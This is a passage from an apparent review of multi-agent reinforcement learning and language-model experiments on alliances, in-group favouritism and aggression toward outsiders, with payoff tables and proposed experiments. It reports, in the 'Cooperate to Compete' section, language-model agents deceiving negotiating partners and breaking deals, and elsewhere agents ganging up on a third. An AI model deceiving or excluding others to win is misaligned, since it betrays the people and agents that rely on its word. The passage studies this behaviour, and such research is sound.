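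In two of their simple games, three players each choose heads or tails and divide one point. Two of the players are learners, and the third always chooses heads.

In Odd One Out, a player whose choice differs from both of the others takes the whole point. If all three choose alike, each gets a third. The learners' payoffs, with the row learner's first, are:

| | Other learner: heads | Other learner: tails |
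|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1 |
| **Tails** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the other learner chooses heads, tails earns 1 and heads earns 1/3. If the other chooses tails, both choices earn nothing. So tails, which never matches the stubborn player's choice, never earns less than heads and sometimes earns more. But when both learners choose tails, the stubborn player is the odd one out and takes the whole point.

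Suppose the learners instead agree that each will choose heads with probability m. Together they get 2/3 when both choose heads and 1 when exactly one does, so their expected total is

(2/3)m² + 2m(1 − m)

The partners' combined payoff is highest at m = 3/4, where they earn 3/4 of a point, or 3/8 each. The agreement is fragile because a learner that breaks it by always choosing tails earns the full 3/4 itself and leaves its partner with nothing.

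Matching reverses the rule: the odd one out gets nothing and the other two share the point.

| | Other learner: tails | Other learner: heads |
|---|---|---|
| **Tails** | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
| **Heads** | 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Two learners that both choose tails shut out the stubborn player and get 1/2 each. The obstacle is fear that the partner will choose heads, rather than greed, since neither learner can gain by betraying the other. If the partner chooses tails with probability t, a learner expects t/2 from tails and t/2 + (1 − t)/3 from heads. Heads is better unless the partner is certain to choose tails, and a learner that is still trying out both actions never is.

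In simulations of Matching, the learners ended up choosing heads and earning 1/3 each from every starting point except the alliance itself. In Odd One Out, both learners tended towards choosing tails and earning nothing, although small differences at the start could change the path considerably. The payoffs suggest why these differences matter. A learner gains 2m/3 by switching from heads to tails, where m is now its partner's probability of choosing heads, so if one learner switches first, the other has much less to gain by switching too.

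Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 symmetric three-player games at random and tried eleven policies for the stubborn player in each. They found an alliance dilemma in 54 percent of the games, and 12 percent of those were strict. A game counted if any of the eleven policies produced a dilemma, so the 54 percent measures how often a stubborn player could create one, which is more often than players would meet one in ordinary play.

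### Contracts

The same difficulty appeared in a longer game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or discard it. The player with the most chips at the end wins a reward of 1, and players who tie for first share it.

Giving a chip to a rival helps the rival and brings the giver nothing by itself, so the learners came to discard all their chips, and each earned 1/3 in a three-way draw. Two players who exchanged chips would have earned 1/2 each. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one learner with a program that copied another learner's gifts, the copied learner started giving, and the two shared first place. So a learner could join an alliance once it had a reliable partner, but no two learners became reliable partners on their own.

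The researchers then let agents make contracts. At every step, an agent could name a partner, the action it wanted from that partner and the action it would take in return. If two agents' proposals matched, the game forced both to comply. When only two of the three agents could make contracts, those two consistently shared first place and the third got nothing. When all three could make contracts, they competed for partners, and discarding became less common.

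In a second version, agents could break their promises. They had six steps to carry out the promised action and lost a point of reward if they failed. Agents at first learned never to sign, because they acted almost at random early in training and kept breaking their contracts. To get past that stage, the researchers made agents propose randomly chosen contracts at least half the time during training. The agents first signed promises to discard and later promises to give. In the end two agents usually shared the win, though they gave fewer chips than when contracts were binding.

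In these games, contracts solve the two partners' dilemma, but the third player's reward falls from 1/3 to zero. Nobody attacks the third player, and it has no group identity. It loses only because the other two reached a deal.

Sharan and Adak (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, trained standard learning agents on a four-player game of temporary alliances and betrayal. The agents earned about half the maximum reward and occasionally made illegal moves, and Sharan and Adak report that the agents struggled with coalitions. The result is weak evidence on whether agents can learn to ally, because this version of the game left out negotiation and the training reward mainly encouraged legal moves and short games.

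### Learning to judge who is a friend

Agents can form coalitions without contracts if their training gives them practice in working out who is on their side. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, kept the rules of several games but changed whose scores counted towards each agent's reward. Each training episode runs like this:

1. The program divides the agents at random into groups, some of which may have only one member.
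2. It gives each agent random weights on its own score and on the scores of others in its group. Each agent's weights add up to 1.
3. Each agent sees a noisy version of everyone's weights and a measure of how unreliable each number is. The program draws the noise separately for each agent and each relationship.
4. The agents play, and each earns the weighted sum of the scores.

With three agents, the weights might be:

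| | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's reward** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **B's reward** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **C's reward** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If A scores 4 points and the others score none, A's reward is 3 and B's is 2.4. Baker calls A and B a soft team because they share rewards, but not equally. B gains more from A's points than from its own. Neither agent's reward depends directly on C's score. The main experiments used no negative weights, so no agent was rewarded for another's loss.

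When noise keeps an agent from telling by the numbers whether another agent is a friend, it has to watch how that agent behaves. After training, Baker tested the agents with ordinary selfish rewards and no uncertainty, so any cooperation had to come from what they had already learned.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained only on selfish rewards always defected. Agents trained with soft teams and noise cooperated with one another, and they defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. This is reciprocity, and it depended on what the agents knew during training:

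| Training | Behaviour in the selfish game |
|---|---|
| Soft teams, with separate noise and separate levels of uncertainty | Cooperation with cooperators, defection against defectors |
| Soft teams, with identical noise for both agents | Constant defection |
| Soft teams, with separate noise but the same level of uncertainty | Cooperation, often even with a constant defector |
| Nearly equal sharing within teams, without noise | No reciprocity |

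Soft teams without noise produced less stable reciprocity, so sharing rewards was not enough by itself. The agents also needed to know different things about their relationship, so that one could learn something from the other's behaviour.

Agents trained with uncertainty also learned about reputation. In one test, an agent watched others play and then met one of them for the first time in the last round. It defected more often against a player it had seen defect. Agents trained without uncertainty never learned to do this. A harder test required an agent to remember a cooperative partner and distinguish it from a constant defector. Agents passed only if they had trained with uncertainty and had often played against earlier versions of themselves, and even those agents did not perform perfectly.

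To study teams, Baker used a five-player game called Prisoner's Buddy, in which each agent chooses a partner or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gains 1. An agent can therefore gain by betraying its partner. If A leaves B for a new partner while B still chooses A, A gets 3 points, 2 from the new partnership and 1 from B's choice, and B loses 2. Selfish learners formed no teams and scored nothing. Agents trained with soft teams formed pairs and often kept the same partner for most of an episode.

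### Ganging up on the third

An agent without a partner in Prisoner's Buddy only misses the chance to score, but in Oasis, a simulated physical world with three agents, it can die. Every agent loses one unit of health per step. The only food source supplies between 2.1 and 2.7 units per step, enough for two agents but not for three. Agents can also attack each other. Each attack takes 5 units of health from the victim, and health is capped at 20. An agent earns 1 point for each step it survives and loses 100 points when it dies, and is then out of play for 100 steps.

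Two agents can secure the food by driving off the third. But if one partner is injured in the fight, the other may then do better to side with the agent they drove off, which returns at full health.

Selfish learners died more often than agents trained with soft teams and noise, and their deaths fell fairly evenly on all three agents. Among the agents trained with soft teams and noise, up to 90 percent of the deaths in an episode fell on a single agent. Baker concludes that two agents had formed a coalition and mostly kept the third away from the food. The signs of a coalition were weaker when agents trained without the noise.

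Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing agents learn coalitional violence on their own. The evidence is indirect, though, because agents can die from attacks or hunger and the share of deaths doesn't distinguish between the two. The coalition also controlled the food less consistently, and earned less, than two agents Baker trained as a permanent team against the third.

The attacks make sense as instrumental aggression, since driving off the third agent leaves enough food for the other two. Scarcity gave the selfish learners the same incentive, but the other learners had also practiced cooperating with agents who might or might not be friends. Training meant to make agents more cooperative therefore also enabled two of them to gang up on a third, though it still reduced the total number of deaths.

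### Cooperation without contracts since 2025

More recent experiments have found other ways for agents to become reliable partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma without shared rewards. Each agent played another learner half the time and a simple program with randomly chosen rules the other half. It could remember the whole episode but wasn't told which kind of opponent it faced.

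The researchers traced the resulting cooperation through three steps:

1. Facing many different programs, an agent learns to work out its opponent's rule and adapt to it within the episode.
2. An opponent can exploit an agent that adapts, by making concessions the agent's best response and so taking more than a fair share.
3. When two agents try this on each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

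The agents stopped cooperating and defected against each other when Weis and colleagues told them whom they were playing or removed the simple programs. As in Baker's work, uncertainty about the other player made agents respond to how it behaved. But every game had only two players, so the experiments show a way to build trust between partners and don't test whether agents form coalitions against others.

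Choosing partners also helps agents cooperate. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) describes leaving a defector for someone else as a weak form of ostracism, since the defector can't keep exploiting the same cooperator. According to *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), partner choice led to cooperation when learners saw only their neighbours' past actions, but to much less of it when they also saw who each opponent was. With that information, a defector only had to learn to exploit the partners it selected, while a cooperator had to learn to retaliate against every defector that might select it. In both cases, exclusion depends on an agent's past actions, and an agent that starts cooperating can regain partners.

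Language models can negotiate alliances without being trained on the game they are playing. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four players competed for territory, each with a secret goal. They could make private deals, but nothing enforced them. The models kept about 70 percent of their agreements and human players kept 65 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Judging by their written reasoning, the models sent deceptive messages in 20 percent of negotiations. Preventing an agent from negotiating cut its win rate from 22.2 to 12.3 percent, while a prompt encouraging deception raised it to 32.7 percent. Both alliances and betrayal therefore helped agents win, but the agents' skill at them came from their earlier training and their prompts.

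*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a smaller case in which three agents competed for cheap working hours. In four of six trials, the first agent used an option to back one of its competitors. It always backed the same one, leaving out the third agent, and sometimes said it did so to create an ally. Six trials are too few to show how often this would happen.

### Seeing outsiders as all alike

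Coalitions of this kind change with the partners available. For a group to last, agents need a way to recognise members and a reason to treat them differently from outsiders. Conflict between groups could provide that reason, but it isn't necessary.

Montrey and Shultz (2019), in *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, simulated 1,000 individuals who each played a Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly with ten neighbours. They randomly assigned each individual to one of two groups, and membership had no effect on payoffs. A player who cooperated gave up 1 unit of payoff so that the other player gained 3.

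Each individual estimates two probabilities for each partner: p, that the partner will cooperate if the individual does, and q, that the partner will cooperate if the individual defects. It cooperates when

pb − c > qb

which with these payoffs means that p must exceed q by more than 1/3. Both estimates start at 1/2, so everyone begins by defecting. If the partner defects every time as well, q falls to 1/3 after one round, 1/4 after two and 1/7 after five. The gap between p and q is then 0.36, and the individual tries cooperating. By learning in this way, the population reached a cooperation rate of about 84 percent, with no difference between groups.

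Montrey and Shultz then made one change, giving each individual a single pair of estimates for all outsiders while keeping separate estimates for each member of its own group. Suppose an individual has just become willing to cooperate, and its partner defects. The individual's p drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and the gap shrinks to 0.19. It then stops cooperating with that partner alone if they belong to the same group, but with every outsider it knows if the partner is an outsider. Those outsiders respond by defecting against the individual and other members of its group, who respond in turn.

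Cooperation with outsiders rose quickly at first, because individuals pooled what they learned from all outsiders, but then it collapsed while cooperation within groups survived. This produced strong in-group favouritism without natural selection, rivalry between groups or any dislike of outsiders. Defecting in this game means withholding help, so the model explains favouritism but not attacks.

The favouritism weakened when cooperation brought larger benefits. It also weakened when there were more groups, because fewer of an individual's neighbours then belonged to the same outside group. Having fewer neighbours reduced it when there were twenty groups, but not when there were two.

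Montrey and Shultz program the individuals in this model to see outsiders as alike, but trained agents can learn this shortcut if a visible mark predicts behaviour. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (2021), Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues tested this in a game where six players pair up to row boats across a river and collect apples on the other side. Paddling together is fastest, but a player that paddles while its partner flails loses reward. Every player is purple or teal and also wears a badge that identifies it throughout an episode.

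The researchers trained a learning agent among 20 programmed players. Half were good rowing partners and half were bad, and half were purple and half were teal. The researchers varied how closely colour correlated with good rowing, then tested the agent among new players whose colour was unrelated to how well they rowed.

All learners from strongly biased communities still chose partners more by colour than by behaviour. The researchers measured this with an index on which random choice gives a score between about −10 and 10, and choosing only by colour gives between 28 and 48. The average scores were:

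| Agent and length of episode | First race | Last race |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, 2 races | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| Memory, 2 races | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| No memory, 8 races | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Memory, 8 races | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Agents with memory relied less on colour by the last race, as one would expect if they remembered how some partners had rowed. Longer episodes also reduced this reliance. But no type of agent reliably ignored colour, even though the badges and the rowing gave them the information they needed to do better.

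The learners therefore applied a group distinction from training to new players, as hostility must under premise 5. This is only weak evidence of a lasting disposition, because the test looked just like the training. It also does not show in-group favouritism, because the index counts a preference for either colour. Purple and teal learners both trained in every kind of community, so a purple learner that had met helpful teal players could score highly by avoiding its own colour.

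Language-model agents also seem to treat a group label as a guide to conduct. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents favoured their own group after seeing its members favour each other, but an individual's reputation could override this.

### Group distinctions built in by the designer

In other simulations, agents treat groups differently because the designer has written the difference into their rewards or starting opinions. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each of 64 agents a different string of six artificial genes. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus its opponent's payoff multiplied by h, the share of genes they had in common. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation then raises an agent's reward when

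hb > c

The agents could not see one another's genes, but they could recognise each opponent and learn a separate response to it. They learned to cooperate with close relatives and defect against distant ones, about where Hamilton's rule predicts when h is the measure of relatedness. With ordinary rewards, they all defected.

Similarity of this kind doesn't divide a population into neat groups. If b = 2 and c = 1, two agents cooperate when they share more than half their genes. Among three agents with genes 000000, 110000 and 001100, the first shares four genes with each of the others and cooperates with both. The other two share only two genes, so they defect against each other. Since h is never negative, even agents with no genes in common have no reason to accept a loss in order to harm each other.

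*Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (Volkmer and Alsabah, 2022) simulates agents with needs for food, safety, company, certainty and a sense of competence. The agents choose among hard-coded plans according to these needs. A successful attack strongly satisfies the need for competence. Attacking a friend greatly reduces an agent's sense of belonging, but attacking a disliked agent, such as an outsider it was built to view negatively, reduces it little or not at all.

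Volkmer and Alsabah ran each of three scenarios nine times. In the first, which had one group, most attacks came early and they were rare afterward. In the second, members of two groups started with opinions of outsiders around −0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. There were more attacks, and after the groups met, most attacks were against outsiders. Members of the same group also formed more friendships. In the third, the two groups' opinions of outsiders started around −0.5, and attacks fell and contact between the groups increased.

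The shift towards attacking outsiders follows almost directly from reducing the downside of doing so. More surprisingly, even with the most negative opinions, the agents mostly left the other group alone, only a handful took part in the conflicts, and in four of the nine runs some agents interacted socially with outsiders. This usually happened when a lonely agent met an outsider and nobody else was nearby.

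It is less clear that hostility caused the stronger friendships within groups. Volkmer and Alsabah attribute them to agents moving around more, both to avoid enemies and to find food. Adding a second group introduced enemies, but it may also have changed the competition for food. A run with two groups and neutral starting opinions would have separated these effects.

A designer's role in forming the groups can also be easy to miss. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models compete for a resource of limited capacity. A program outside the models grouped them into "tribes", usually two opposing groups of three and one loner, using rules for loyalty and defection that favoured agents with similar tendencies. Johnson describes the tribes as forming spontaneously, but leaves open whether the models would form such groups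 unaided. The models could only request the resource or hold back, so the tribes had no way to attack.

### Which results needed competition

| Work | What produced the coalition or distinction | Role of competition | Effect on those left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Enforceable contracts | Rivalry for first place made an alliance worthwhile | Lost their share of the reward |
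| Baker, in Oasis | Practice with uncertain soft teams | Scarce food made an alliance worthwhile | Attacks and loss of food |
| Montrey and Shultz | Treating outsiders as one individual | No contest between groups | Less help |
| Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues | Colour that predicted behaviour | No contest between groups | Less chance of a good partner |
| Rosseau and colleagues | Rewards weighted by similarity | No contest between groups | Less help |
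| Volkmer and Alsabah | Negative starting opinions | Groups met over food, but its effect was not isolated | Attacks |

Premise 4, that agents direct harm along group lines, requires a reason to harm others and a way to choose victims by group. In Oasis, competition gave agents a reason to harm each other, but nothing marked an agent as an outsider before the other two turned on it. The boat race had visible groups, but the players had no reason to attack anyone.

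An experiment could combine the two by colouring the agents in Oasis and letting those of the same colour share rewards in most training episodes. Researchers would then test the agents in groups of three, with individual rewards and only enough food for two. If agents of the same colour joined forces against the third, even when an agent of another colour would have made a stronger ally, they would have learned to choose their targets by group.

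## Contests between fixed teams

In most team games the designer assigns the teams, so agents don't have to find allies or identify outsiders. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI trained agents in three such games in 2018 and 2019. The agents are primitive by today's standards, but they started with no knowledge of the games and no human examples, so what they learned came from the contest and its rewards.

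### Soccer without fouls

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained a population of 32 agents to play two-on-two simulated soccer. Each match ended at the first goal or after 45 seconds. They drew four agents at random for each match, so an agent's teammate in one match could be its opponent in the next.

Players that move at random rarely score, so the agents also earned small rewards for running towards the ball and for sending it towards the opponents' goal. Each agent had its own weights on these rewards and on scoring and conceding. An agent that lost too often to another copied the other agent's network and reward weights, with small random changes, so selection by winning shaped the rewards that each agent learned from.

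The agents learned to pass, although none of the rewards were for passing. At first they all chased the ball. Later the weight on the reward for chasing it shrank, teammates spread out, and passes of more than ten metres became as common as interceptions over the same distance. In one test, the player with the ball faced two opponents and had a teammate to one side. Over 100 trials, an early version of an agent completed at most 31 passes, whichever side the teammate was on, and a later version completed at least 56.

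Liu and colleagues measured conduct toward opponents by counting interceptions and by checking how much an agent's choices changed when they altered the opponents' positions in its observations. Neither measure could reveal aggression, because the researchers had switched off physical contact between players. Fouls were therefore impossible, and an agent could harm the other team only by outplaying it.

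### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, used a game in which two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Players can attack opponents by "tagging" them. A tagged player drops any flag it is carrying and returns to its own base after a delay. The researchers trained a population of 30 agents and mostly matched agents of similar skill.

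Agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as capturing a flag, being tagged, or tagging an opponent with or without a flag. Each agent learned to maximise its internal rewards, while selection favoured agents that won.

During training, the internal reward for tagging an opponent doubled, as did the penalty when opponents captured a flag. An agent therefore gained something from each tag, whether or not the tag helped its team win. Natural selection might similarly produce a liking for attack because attacking had been useful in the past.

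But the researchers gave every agent a positive reward for tagging at the start, and each random change only raised or lowered an existing reward by 20 percent. Selection could therefore change the size of the reward but never turn it into a penalty. The doubling also doesn't show that agents tagged opponents pointlessly, since tagging even an opponent without a flag takes an attacker or defender out of play for a while.

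The agents learned to defend their own base and to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Midway through training they often followed a teammate, but later mostly stopped. They also played well with unfamiliar human teammates. They continued to cooperate in a version without opponents, where pairs of the best agents captured 37 flags per match on average, compared with 44 for agents trained on that version and 14 for scripted players.

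Jaderberg and colleagues measured how skillfully the agents attacked. The agents hit with 80 percent of their tag attempts, compared with 48 percent for humans. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after about a quarter of a second, less than half the time a human took. Even when the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to roughly the human level, the agents won more often than humans did. These measurements don't show whether the agents ever attacked without a reason.

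### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the third game, in which one to three hiders try to stay out of sight of one to three seekers. For the first 40 percent of each episode, the seekers cannot move and no agent receives a reward. At each step after that, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and every seeker gets the opposite. The agents trained by self-play, with a single policy controlling both hiders and seekers.

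The hiders and seekers each had to adapt when the other side succeeded. After about 25 million episodes of chasing, the hiders began to build shelters from boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place far away. After 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to ride on top of a box to the shelter, so the hiders learned to lock every box before building. Teams of two hiders locked 25 percent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. The researchers tracked these strategies by recording how boxes and ramps moved. The hiders mostly dealt with the seekers by shutting them out.

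The agents behaved differently in a variant where two seekers earned 3 points for each of up to 50 food pellets they collected, and three hiders lost the same amount. While the seekers could not move, two hiders pushed them into a corner. The third followed at a distance, then fetched a box to wall the seekers in, leaving its teammates room to get out. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a fort around the food.

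This is intergroup aggression, and it resembles a chimpanzee raid in that several attackers act together against victims who cannot resist. It also protected the food very effectively. The game normally penalised hiders for going near the walls once the seekers could move. When the researchers applied the penalty from the start, the hiders stayed near the middle and used a long box to push the seekers away, which took twice as much training to learn. With no penalty, they learned to trap the seekers in half the usual time. The hiders adjusted their method to the penalty, as one would expect of instrumental aggression.

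### Selection between groups that never meet

Groups can also compete without meeting, if selection favours the groups whose members do best. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used this kind of competition to make agents cooperate in two five-player social dilemmas (*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*).

In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, as in Perolat and colleagues' orchard, apples stop growing back in areas players have stripped. Players in both games can tag one another, which takes 1 point from the attacker and 50 from the victim.

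Each agent learned from the sum of two rewards:

total reward = reward from the game + internal reward

A small neural network calculated the internal reward from what all five players had recently earned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network adds 0.3 for each apple another player collects. If an agent's cleaning produces four more apples for the others, the agent gains 1.2, more than it would get from picking one apple itself. Without the internal reward, it would do better to pick the apple.

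The networks that calculated these internal rewards evolved over many episodes. In one arrangement, each agent had its own network, and selection depended on that agent's score in the game. In another, all five players in an episode shared a network, and selection depended on the group's total score. The rest of each agent always evolved according to its own score.

The researchers also varied how they assembled the groups, either drawing five players at random from a population of 50 or grouping agents with similar records of cooperation.

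| Groups | Internal reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Total reward near 0 in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest |
| Random | One per agent | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Matched by cooperation | None | No better than random groups |
| Matched by cooperation | One per agent | Very high total reward |
| Random | Shared by all five | Also very high |

In a random group, an agent whose network makes it clean the water helps four others that may do nothing in return. Selection on individual earnings then favours those that do nothing, just as non-altruists outdo altruists within groups in Choi and Bowles's model. Matching cooperators with each other protects them. Sharing a network also protects them, because all five players then have the same internal reward function and none can gain from having a more selfish one.

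Sharing a network also reduced aggression within the group in Harvest, where agents tagged one another less when they shared a network based on recent earnings than when each had its own. This is probably because a tag takes 51 points from the group's total but only 1 from the attacker's own score, so selection on the total counts far more strongly against a network that encourages tagging. But a shared network based on the agents' expected earnings was less stable and led to more tagging in Harvest.

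The groups in Wang and colleagues' study did compete, since networks from successful groups displaced those from others. But no group could affect another's score, so a network could spread only by making its own group do better. In the models of relative reward, harming rivals is an advantage only if agents can affect them, as Choi and Bowles's groups could through war. Wang and colleagues' groups also lasted for only one episode, so agents had no lasting membership to defend.

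*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) tested three teams of two agents in the game Cleanup. It varied how much each agent's reward depended on its own results, its team's and everyone's. The population did best when rewards depended mostly on everyone's results and slightly on the agent's own, or when they depended heavily on the team's. Teams coordinated with one another and took on different roles. Agents that put their team first can therefore work well alongside other teams, at least when no team gains from another's loss.

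### A tournament for language models

Language models already have habits from earlier training when they enter any contest. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) used language models to test the theory that repeated interaction and competition between groups reliably sustain human cooperation together, but that neither does so alone.

Six copies of one model played a tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, under three conditions:

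| Condition | Opponents | Goal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated interaction | All five other players, without teams | Highest personal score |
| Group competition | The three members of the other team | Highest group score |
| Both | Two teammates and three outsiders | Highest group and personal score |

In the prompt, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. A player that defected against a cooperator got 5, and the cooperator got 0. The choices were labelled "action a" and "action b" to avoid cueing the models with familiar words. Every five rounds, the model drafted a plan, criticised it and revised it. Players could leave a match early, and they did not have enough rounds to play every match to its limit.

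Tonini and Galke ran each condition five times with each of three small open models: Qwen3 14b, Phi4 reasoning and Cogito 14b. They also looked separately at the first round of each match, when the prompt did not reveal who the opponent was. The shares of cooperative choices were:

| Model and rounds | Repeated interaction | Group competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, all rounds | 22% | 23% | 32% |
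| Qwen3, first rounds | 27% | 26% | 39% |
| Phi4, all rounds | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Phi4, first rounds | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Cogito, all rounds | 50% | 59% | 55% |
| Cogito, first rounds | 61% | 71% | 65% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 fit the theory, since they cooperated most when the tournament combined both conditions. Most of the increase came from matches between teammates. The gap between cooperation with teammates and with outsiders was largest for Phi4 and smallest for Cogito.

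Tonini and Galke suggest that an external enemy puts pressure on a group to cooperate internally. The scoring is a simpler explanation. If a teammate cooperates, cooperating earns the team 6 points and defecting earns it 5. If the teammate defects, cooperating earns the team 5 and defecting earns it 2. A player trying to maximise the group's score therefore faces no dilemma with a teammate, because cooperating is always better. Against an outsider, defecting earns the group 2 more points than cooperating if the outsider cooperates, and 1 more if it defects. A model that pursues the group's score will therefore favour its teammates, without any hostility to the other team.

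The overall averages are also hard to compare, because players never met a teammate in the group-competition condition, while 6 of the 15 matches in the combined condition were between teammates. If Phi4 still cooperated with outsiders in 13 percent of rounds in the combined condition, and all matches were equally long, cooperating with teammates in 88 percent of rounds would be enough to raise its average to 43 percent.

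The first rounds need a different explanation because players didn't know whom they were facing. In the combined condition, two of a player's five opponents were teammates, so cooperating with an unknown opponent could help the player's team, whereas under group competition all opponents were outsiders. A useful control would remove the rival team but keep the player's own team and its goal of a high group score. If teammates cooperated just as much, the rivalry would not explain their cooperation.

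Cogito didn't fit the pattern, because it cooperated most when every opponent belonged to the team it was supposed to beat. It also did worst on questions about the rules, the state of the game and its opponents' behaviour. Tonini and Galke suspect that it did not understand the game well enough to play strategically, though they mention its unusual training method as another possible cause. If poor understanding is the reason, favouring teammates in this tournament took some skill, and Cogito's cooperation with the other team is not evidence of goodwill toward outsiders.

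### Winning and gratuitous harm

Beating an opponent whose loss is one's own gain does not show hostility. To see why, write an agent's preference as

U = x + γy

where x is its own team's result, y is the other team's, and γ, as in the formula of Böhm and colleagues, is how much it cares about outsiders. In a zero-sum game y = −x, so

U = x − γx = (1 − γ)x

For every γ below 1, the agent prefers whatever makes x larger. It therefore ranks its options the same way whether it wants its opponents to suffer (γ = −0.5), is indifferent to them (γ = 0) or cares about them half as much as about its own side (γ = 0.5), so an observer cannot infer which attitude it has from watching it win.

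Gratuitous harm is harm that does nothing for the agent's own side. A strictly zero-sum game has no such harm, because anything that hurts one side helps the other. The hiders that walled in the seekers were protecting their own score. Tags made in a Capture the Flag match after one team can no longer lose would come closer to gratuitous harm, but Jaderberg and colleagues did not report those tags separately.

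A serious objection to taking comfort from this is that if γ makes no difference to an agent's results, training doesn't remove hostility any more than it rewards it. An agent trained only against enemies also gets no practice in holding back, because it never meets an outsider it would do better to leave alone. During training, the rules "hinder anyone who isn't on my team" and "hinder those whose loss helps my team" work equally well, and they differ only when the agent meets an outsider who isn't a rival.

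Work by Weis and colleagues gives this objection some support. Their agents failed to cooperate when they had no simple programs to train against. The researchers argue that without varied opponents, an agent has no incentive to learn to adapt to whoever it faces. However, their games had no teams and rewarded defection, so the result concerns missing cooperation rather than gratuitous harm.

The objection is strongest for agents like those in Capture the Flag. Their internal reward for tagging would remain in a match where tagging did not help the team, and if they continued learning from it, they would have a reason to keep attacking.

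An experimenter can separate hostility from the wish to win only by offering players a harmless way to do equally well. Two-pool games, like the one Weisel and Böhm ran with football fans, offer one. *Social bonding in groups of humans selectively increases inter-status information exchange* uses a version in which each unit a player puts in either pool gives every member of the player's group 0.5, and each unit in the harmful pool also takes 0.5 from every member of the other group.

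Equal payoffs cause a problem with artificial agents, because an indifferent agent has no reason to prefer either pool and might choose the harmful one half the time. The experimenter can solve this by varying what the harmful pool pays. Suppose there are two teams of three, and the harmful pool gives each teammate 0.5 + d. Choosing it over the harmless pool adds 3d to the team's total and takes 1.5 from the outsiders. An agent that maximises its team's total plus γ times the outsiders' total will choose it when

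3d − 1.5γ > 0

or, more simply, when d > γ/2.

| Attitude to outsiders | Harmful pool must pay each teammate |
|---|---|
| Hostile (γ = −0.2) | More than 0.4 |
| Indifferent (γ = 0) | More than 0.5 |
| Concerned (γ = 0.2) | More than 0.6 |

A hostile agent will give up some of its team's reward to harm the other team, while an agent with restraint will do harm only if its team gains from it. The test works only if each team is rewarded for its own total. If the agents were rewarded for their lead over the other team, even an indifferent agent would choose the harmful pool whenever that pool gave teammates any reward.

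An agent might also choose the harmful pool because it has never learned restraint, rather than out of hostility. Training it further in the new game, with reward only for the team's own total, should help to distinguish the two. A habit should fade once harming outsiders lowers the team's reward, whereas an agent with an internal reward for harm may continue despite the loss.

The same test could use Capture the Flag. Each team would have its own flags to collect, so neither could affect the other's score. Each tag would slightly lower the tagger's own score, and some players would belong to neither team. If the agents tag everyone alike, they lack restraint in general. If they give up points to tag their old opponents and leave the neutral players alone, the harm is gratuitous and directed at a group.

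## Group favouritism and hostility in language-model agents

Unlike the agents in hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag, language models start an experiment already trained on an enormous amount of human text, including many accounts of feuds, wars and team sports, and then trained further to behave like helpful assistants. The experiments below do not train the models any further. The agents adapt only by reading a record of past events in each prompt, and they lose that adaptation if the researchers delete the record.

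Such experiments therefore test which situations bring out favouritism or hostility that a model can already produce. They can't show how competitive training would change the model. The populations are also small, from four to 64 agents. Lee, Bu and colleagues argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) that a genuine society of AI agents would need individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy and large scale, and that existing simulations have only some of these.

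### Labels when giving costs nothing

Around 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel began dividing people into meaningless groups and asking them to share out points between two others. People tended to favour the member of their own group. Language models do the same, but Yujiao Chen noticed that in the published tests the model could never keep any points for itself, so favouring its group cost it nothing. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen compared that task with one in which generosity has a price:

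1. A program sorts eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold.
2. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between two others, one from each group. A log records who gave what to whom, and which group everyone belongs to.
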